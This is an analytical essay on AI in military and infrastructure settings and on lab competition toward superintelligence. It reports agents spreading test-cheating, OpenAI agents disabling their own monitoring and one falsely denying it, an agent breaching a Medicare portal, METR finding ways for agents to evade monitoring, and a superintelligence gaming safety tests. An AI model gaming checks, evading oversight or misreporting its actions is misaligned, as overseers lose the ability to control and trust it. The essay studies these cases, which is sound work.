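Catching cheats did much less to prevent further cheating than one would hope. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34 per cent of the agents that saw the rejected cheats went on to cheat, perhaps partly because the record showed them how. An inspector who published the details of every arms-control violation might have the same problem, especially if the punishment was mild.

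In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds after that. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

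The spread of cheating also had clear limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a new problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so not all current models share this weakness. But a country that relied on a mixture of systems, or had to work with a rival's, couldn't assume that all of them would be as honest as the best. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and studied only programming problems, so military agents might find fewer shortcuts or more tempting ones.

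### From today's models to a superintelligence

GPT-5.2 started a nuclear war in a game, but this does not show that a superintelligence would start one. Many of the failures above look like failures of judgement, and a superintelligence would, more or less by definition, have better judgement. It might see immediately that a concession would leave everyone better off, and its advice might not change with the language of the question.

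A more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have a better objective. An AI whose only objective was to win Touchent's game would launch every time, however intelligent it was, because launching always won. The experiments are most useful for showing how easily people can write instructions that reward something terrible without mentioning it.

Simulated crises are much less useful for proving that a machine is safe. Suppose a protector made one critical decision a year, and people wanted no more than a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake in a century. Each decision could then have at most about a 0.01 per cent chance of going wrong. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need around 30,000 simulated crises without a failure. That is quite feasible, since Jensen and colleagues collected more than ten times as many answers.

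The simulations would have to resemble the real crises, and nobody knows what those will look like. League and Dawson point out that repeating a test doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. A superintelligence would make this worse, because it would probably be very good at telling a simulation from reality. If it wanted people to trust it with an arsenal, it would have a strong reason to pass all 30,000 tests.

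## Incidents and results from AI used in defence and public infrastructure

Armed forces, companies and public agencies already use AI in settings where mistakes have real consequences. The record of this use avoids the main weakness of simulated crises because it involves real ships and hospitals. But it is patchy, and some of the most important parts come from anonymous sources.

### The Chinese ship

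In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had helped to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

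*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.

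Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation before anyone reached the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits an analyst with finding the mistake. In both accounts, a person caught the error by checking the original evidence.

That check worked, but it came very late. Unlike Petrov, who didn't fully trust the new Soviet warning system in 1983, the American commanders had little reason to doubt the chatbot's guess, because it looked like any other intelligence report. Labelling the claims that came from a chatbot would be a simple improvement. Officers would still need to check the evidence, though, and they might not have time if the threat were a missile instead of a cargo ship.

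The story rests on four anonymous sources, two for the plans to board and two for the aircraft. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have to take the sources' word that the intelligence report was wrong. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

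The remark about nearly starting a war is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but both countries would have had strong reasons to avoid fighting. More worryingly, according to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching them. Different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, even as the Pentagon pushes to become an "AI-first" force.

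### Old data and human mistakes

AI may also have been involved in a much deadlier case, an American strike that hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Members of the U.S. Senate wrote in July that the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. The Decoder reported that the military had used AI to pick thousands of targets and had missed a note identifying one of them as a school. Three senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material the senators released does not independently establish either this failure or the one involving the ship.

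If these reports are right, the AI in Minab worked from bad records and did not invent anything, but the pace made careful checking difficult. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. A far more intelligent machine might detect that a building looked like a school, but it would still need recent pictures and somebody able to question its list of targets.

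People make similar mistakes without AI. In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times (2025), a data link had been down for about three hours that evening, and the jets the ship targeted had shown up as "unknown" rather than "friendly". People had wrongly expected the link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft to be working. AI is therefore better compared with a tired crew using faulty equipment than with a perfect analyst, but nobody has published the error rates needed for that comparison.

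### Software flaws as a civilian test

AI is already used at great scale on flawed software, which is a national liability, and the results are much easier to count than intelligence failures. Security researchers give each publicly recorded flaw a number, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A rival count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

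Finding so many flaws is a success if someone fixes them before an attacker uses them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. The company credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has had less success with software the company does not own. Since April, the project has given outside organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important programs. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws it finds to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of these reports.

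VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
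| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic recorded 11,813 new possible flaws and 15 fixes.

These figures make the project look worse than it probably is. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The ledger is also incomplete, since VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. Some of the increase in confirmed repairs may come from better record-keeping, and about seven in eight of the flaws still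 had none.

### Why finding runs ahead of fixing

A model can search thousands of programs at once, but fixing the real flaws is slower. Someone has to confirm that each flaw exists, write a repair, and test that the repair doesn't break anything else. The owner of every affected machine then has to install it, which for a waterworks may mean stopping the pumps.

Even the first step, manually reviewing possible flaws, has been too slow. In October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It has since let maintainers ask for scans and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work to people who may already be overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

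That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that external reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they examined. The difference may be because curl's developers have already removed most of the flaws a model could find, so a larger share of its reports are false alarms. Whatever the reason, a maintainer can't infer much about the next report from an average success rate.

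Delay in fixing software flaws has become more dangerous because different models often find the same ones. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance each month of independently finding an unfixed flaw, the chance over three months would be about 27 per cent. If better models raised the monthly chance to 30 per cent, the three-month chance would rise to about 66 per cent. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this kind of rediscovery as a reason to shorten the time before the company publishes a serious flaw. From January 2027, maintainers will normally have 30 days to repair one instead of 90.

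A shorter deadline for disclosing a flaw helps if it leads to a quicker repair, but it can do harm if the flaw becomes public before it is repaired. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure can't always be repaired in time and says it will agree on a separate timetable for them. This is sensible, but it also means some of the systems a country most needs to protect will stay exposed the longest.

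Attackers have not used most of the new flaws. VulnCheck puts the share they exploit at a steady 1.4 per cent or so. Because the total is growing, that would come to about 670 flaws in 2025 and 1,400 so far in 2026. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but their count is also rising. Greig (2026) reported for The Record that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

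Fixes can also help attackers. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see what its makers changed and learn how to attack machines still running the old one. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to do this faster. So far, AI seems to have helped defenders find flaws more than it has helped attackers use them, a VulnCheck researcher told Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But that advantage is worth much less to an organisation that installs fixes slowly.

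### When repairs cause outages

An organisation can damage its own systems by rushing. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, which would make AI an indirect cause at most. The director may well be right, but outsiders have no technical account to check the explanation against.

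Suppose an electricity company has 1,000 security flaws to repair, and attackers would use 14 of them against it. If each hurried repair has a 1 per cent chance of stopping an important system, repairing everything at once would prevent 14 attacks and cause about ten outages. If the company could identify 100 flaws that included 12 of the dangerous ones, repairing those first would prevent 12 attacks and cause about one outage, and the company could then test the other repairs properly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, similarly advises security teams to consider which flaws attackers are using and which systems matter most, instead of relying on severity scores alone.

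A superintelligence could probably do this sorting very well, and it might write and test repairs as quickly as it found flaws, but it would still need authority to install them. Microsoft can repair its own products, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own internal systems. The backlog is worst where whoever finds a flaw has to wait for someone else to fix it. Giving an AI authority to change the software in every power station would remove much of that delay, but a single bad repair could then spread to all of them.

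### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The Australian government learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had in June breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

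The three-month delay matters as much as the breach. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If an American company's agent had entered a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might have found the intrusion before anyone explained it. They would then have had to decide whether it was an accident or espionage, and they might not have believed an American assurance that the agent had acted on its own.

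Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation, but thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks.

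If persistence was the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because an agent can switch off a safeguard that is in its way even if it doesn't want power. People who manage an arsenal also need to know afterwards what the system did, so the false denial may be more serious than the original mistake.

None of the published cases caused a catastrophe. METR considered why in its October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had judged that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted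 from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This makes it hard to extend today's safety record to a superintelligent protector. A superintelligence would, by definition, lack the capability limits that METR thinks are the main reason for that record. Anthropic's safeguards may improve, but several years without incidents involving weaker models would not show that they had improved enough.

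### Claims of success

Claimed successes in defence deserve as much scrutiny as failures. In the clearest example, Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. That much warning would give a government time to move troops, warn allies and try to negotiate.

But one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Suppose that, before the invasion, someone thought the system was equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose 80 per cent could be trusted, or no better than a coin toss. The invasion should raise their confidence in the system from 50 per cent to only about 62 per cent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5)). To judge its skill, they would need all its forecasts, including any of wars that didn't happen. American officials were also warning about a Russian attack by late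 2021, so it isn't clear how much the AI added.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said that AI speeds up intelligence work and so allows missions that would have been impossible years ago. Defense One (2026) reported his remarks in August, a few months after an analyst in the same command produced the false report about the Chinese ship. The two accounts may both be true, since a tool that saves hours on most days can still make a disastrous mistake on one of them. Stories about remarkable missions can't show whether the tool reduces errors overall. Bradley also warned that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was making leaders less confident in digital information.

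The Chinese company MizarVision says that it identified American weapons and equipment in the Middle East before the war with Iran, and that it tracked American forces "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the company does not disclose its data sources or publicly list its clients. These are advertising claims, but they are worth taking seriously because satellite images and transponder signals from ships and aircraft are widely available. If they are true, the United States is less able to hide its military movements and China gets better warning of them, which might prevent a surprise attack or help someone plan one.

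Companies also report stopping misuse. Schuler notes that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to gather targeting information on American naval forces. It is not known how many similar users the company missed.

### What incident reports leave out

The public learns about a failure only if someone notices it and then decides to reveal it. Suppose a company notices half of its agents' serious misbehaviour and publishes a quarter of what it notices. If it published 19 cases, about 152 would have occurred. Another company with 152 cases might publish none and appear to have had none. OpenAI's long list may therefore reflect greater openness, worse agents, or both.

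Secrecy hides military successes as well as failures. An agency that foresees an attack may keep quiet to protect its methods, and a flaw that engineers repair in time leaves no victim to report it. Journalists are also more likely to hear about an operation that nearly went wrong than about thousands of correct routine reports.

The number of uses is also missing. One such error would be alarming if American analysts had produced 10,000 reports with AI by the time of the ship incident, but it might compare well with human work if they had produced ten million. Even a low error rate can produce many errors when use is heavy. For illustration, if three million military personnel each asked a chatbot one question on 250 days a year, they would get 750 million answers. One serious error per million answers would mean 750 a year, and the armed forces would need to catch nearly all of them.

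Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who wrote about the ship and the Minab strike, want the government's inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both. The inspectors could also count the intelligence reports that relied on AI, record how often someone had to correct them, and compare them with reports analysts wrote without it.

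## The record of laboratories and governments under competition

Competition can do damage long before an incident occurs, because companies and armed forces may shorten their checks to keep up with one another. AI companies publish safety policies and test results, and governments publish strategies and orders. These documents show fairly clearly that the checks have changed, but it is much harder to tell from them how much of the change competition caused.

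### Brundage's evidence from 2025

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition was already making companies cut corners. One sign was that outside experts had less time to test new models. Companies usually publish a "system card" describing how they tested a model, and by 2025 they typically reported a few days to a few weeks of outside testing. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023.

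Brundage also pointed to weak security. RAND researchers had found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out hackers working for a capable government, but the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A Chinese national had reportedly stolen trade secrets from Google, and Anthropic had only recently claimed that it could keep out sophisticated attackers without state backing.

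The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce what it was doing and stay more careful than the rival. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already created a serious danger, it would add little to that danger itself.

That reasoning works better for some dangers than others. If one company sells a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, a second model adds little danger, because terrorists need only one. But every company that carelessly trains a powerful system runs its own risk of losing control of it. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, going from one careless company to three would raise the chance of at least one failure from 10 to about 27 per cent.

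### Testing and security in late 2026

Outside testing has improved in some ways since Brundage wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

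An evaluator who works inside a company all year depends much less on the last few weeks before a release. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) gives an idea of what such access can uncover. Two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI watched its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. Someone who tested only a finished model would probably have missed this. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Still, the power to check and report is weaker than the power to delay a release.

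eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that a start-up called Cathedral had used AI agents to enter those systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that the agents had not reached its model weights, source code or users' conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The intrusion suggests that a determined government would get into some of the company's systems. It doesn't show that a spy could steal a model, because companies usually guard model weights more closely than business records.

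### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up with their capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. Anthropic argued that if the careful companies stopped, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

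Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had also found it hard to tell from tests whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and thought companies would need government help to reach the highest levels of security. It replaced the old promise with separate accounts of what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it would publish regular reports on the risks from its models.

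The case for Anthropic dropping its promise to stop is reasonable if one careful company can't slow the others. But such a promise matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped it as competition was increasing that disadvantage. Other companies and governments could fairly conclude that similar promises would not last either.

In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), it accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted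 more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. A group this varied probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what the company should do about it.

### Restraint at Moonshot

The Chinese company Moonshot provides some evidence that competition does not always weaken safety. When it released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

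The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking. In November it also published the model's weights, which lets other people train the model on the missing material. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading model with public weights on the tester Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December. Moonshot took a real precaution, and it seems to have lost little by doing so. Accepting a precaution that lost it the lead would be a much harder test, and closer to the one Anthropic faced.

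### Haste or better methods?

Companies can release models faster without being careless. A team that has tested ten models should test the eleventh more quickly, and AI can now do some of the testing. Brundage accepts that such improvements explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily discovered problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that widely used coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated on programming problems.

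These examples suggest that testing got worse, but they don't prove it. Far more people were using the models, and for harder work, so they would have found more faults even if testing had been as good as before.

A rough calculation shows how much better the methods would have to be. Suppose testers have a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each day. They would find it 84 per cent of the time in 90 days, but only 18 per cent of the time in ten. If better methods tripled the daily chance, they would still find it only 46 per cent of the time in ten days. To match the old 90 days, the daily chance would have to rise to about 17 per cent, more than eight times as high. Automated testing might achieve that for flaws that show up in a quick, repeatable test. It seems much less likely to do so for behaviour that appears only after an agent has worked for weeks, or for a model that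 detects it is being tested.

Comparing the same company's decisions under different amounts of competitive pressure would provide better evidence. If a company cut testing short whenever a rival announced a new model, competition would be the natural explanation. Evaluators inside the company could collect the dates of tests and rival announcements without revealing how the models work.

Anthropic's explanation of its February decision is more direct evidence than release dates, because the company named its competitors as a reason. But a company may blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway. Even a company with no rivals would be tempted to release a product sooner, because it would earn money sooner.

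### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, Amodei proposed that everyone slow down together. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

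His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would let evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training and research would continue throughout.

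Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour researchers need to study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom similarly argues that safety work goes fastest once the real system exists.

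The year or two would be hard to gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of the American lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead is six to twelve months, democracies can gain at most a year by themselves, and only by using up the whole lead. Any more time depends on China, so the third step is both essential and the hardest to achieve.

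Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of a Chinese lead too vague. Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A drone force also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, which a better AI model does not supply. By available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. Bauschard also points out that Amodei says AI might escape human control, but then assumes that China's AI would obey its government.

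He adds that a large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and that it might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. This is his most serious objection, and it fits Fearon's account of declining states. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies "must lead" in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. The company is therefore asking China to cooperate on safety while openly trying to keep it behind. The two aims are compatible, and Washington managed something similar with Moscow in the 1970s, but China has reason to wonder which aim would take priority in a crisis.

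Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the AI industry should decide how fast AI develops. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably, which could mean that the danger is obvious or that the rules would suit the companies already in the lead. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and prefers regulation that companies don't write themselves.

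Amodei has since moved some way towards this. His November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real", but believes a leading company can pull others towards better practices, for example by attracting staff who care about them. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

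Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said that a real slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control, made harder by time pressure.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up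 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may spread the first of Amodei's steps to other companies, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A company that feared falling behind could also stop honouring it, as Anthropic did with its own promise.

### The Pentagon's order to hurry

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for the American armed forces to adopt AI much faster. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. He told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

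This is the plainest official evidence for the claim that competition leads to rushed deployment. Hegseth justified speed by presenting military AI as a race. However, we can't tell from an order to remove obstacles how many tests anyone skipped, and some military testing rules probably caused unnecessary delay. An independent count of the tests that units shortened or waived, and of the faults they found later, would be much more informative.

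Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described a Soviet mistake in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB rewarded officers for sending reports, so they sent many, and much of the information was worthless. If commanders earn credit for adopting AI quickly, they may likewise use it widely without learning much about whether it works.

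### An arms race or a contest in adoption?

Scharre thinks the military competition in AI should not be called an arms race. Scholars use the term when two rivals push each other's defence spending above normal levels, as Britain and Germany did by building battleships before the First World War. Bloomberg had estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, which Scharre considers too small a share for AI to count even as a priority.

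He describes an "adoption competition" instead. The best American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the American armed forces are at least five and perhaps ten years behind the laboratories. A one-year laboratory lead therefore gives almost no advantage on the battlefield. Learning to use AI well will benefit a country more than inventing it first.

The Pentagon's strategy could weaken this argument. If the armed forces did adopt new models within 30 days, a six-month lead would start to matter, and each side would have more reason to fear the other's next release. Defence budgets also exclude most AI spending, because private companies pay for the most advanced systems. Scharre's description fits weapons and military organisation well but superintelligence less well, since a system that could redesign an army's software and plans might also shorten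 the years that adoption takes.

Brundage is more worried about a race for speed. Militaries may hand decisions to machines because their rivals' machines react faster, even if nobody likes the result. Stock exchanges can halt trading when automated traders cause a crash, but war has no equivalent. He calls the military version a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any leader understands what is happening.

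Judging by its public plans, China seems to be competing more to get AI widely used than to build superintelligence quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Since 2023, China has also required a security assessment before companies offer many generative AI services to the public. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that the government worries about losing control of AI, but they let the state delay a release.

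Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange choice in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese race for superintelligence.

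More of the open calls to race have come from the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But some evidence now suggests that China is competing too. Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of building towards superintelligence, and Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected American restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

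A government could have a secret project that doesn't appear in its public plans, and China publishes little about how its armed forces test AI. On the available evidence, companies are racing, the Pentagon has orders to hurry, and the two governments are not yet in an all-out race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if China comes to believe the American account of a race, so China's position is worth describing accurately while it is still fairly relaxed.

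### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The two governments have begun to talk about the danger, but officials have described more agreement than either side has put in writing.

| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
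| November 2026 | People take part in all military decisions made with AI | Spoken remarks by an American official |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 pledge in Lima. The United States, Britain and France had given similar assurances about their own weapons in 2022. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, and nobody has a way to check whether they do. An inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a president is deciding for himself or approving whatever the software recommends.

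After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) set out the dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese text uses the term "AI", and the American text uses "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government committed to any limit on superintelligence in the stricter sense. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit short on breakthroughs.

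Washington could still use the incident channel to explain quickly what had happened if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese system. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and the Medicare breach suggests that it may not know in time. A hotline would also be too slow for a flash war unless the two sides had agreed beforehand on how to stop one. In 2025, Brundage saw no public evidence of much preparation of that kind.

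Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reported that Bessent considered this one of the trip's main achievements. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

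Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Taken literally, the understanding would forbid equipment that navies have had for decades. Scharre points out that some warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches that mode on, because people would react too slowly. The governments would have to decide whether switching on the system counts as taking part in each decision to fire.

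A looser reading would change very little, because people took part at every stage of the operation against the Chinese ship and it still nearly went ahead. A useful agreement would have to specify what the people involved must be able to check and how much time they must have to check it.
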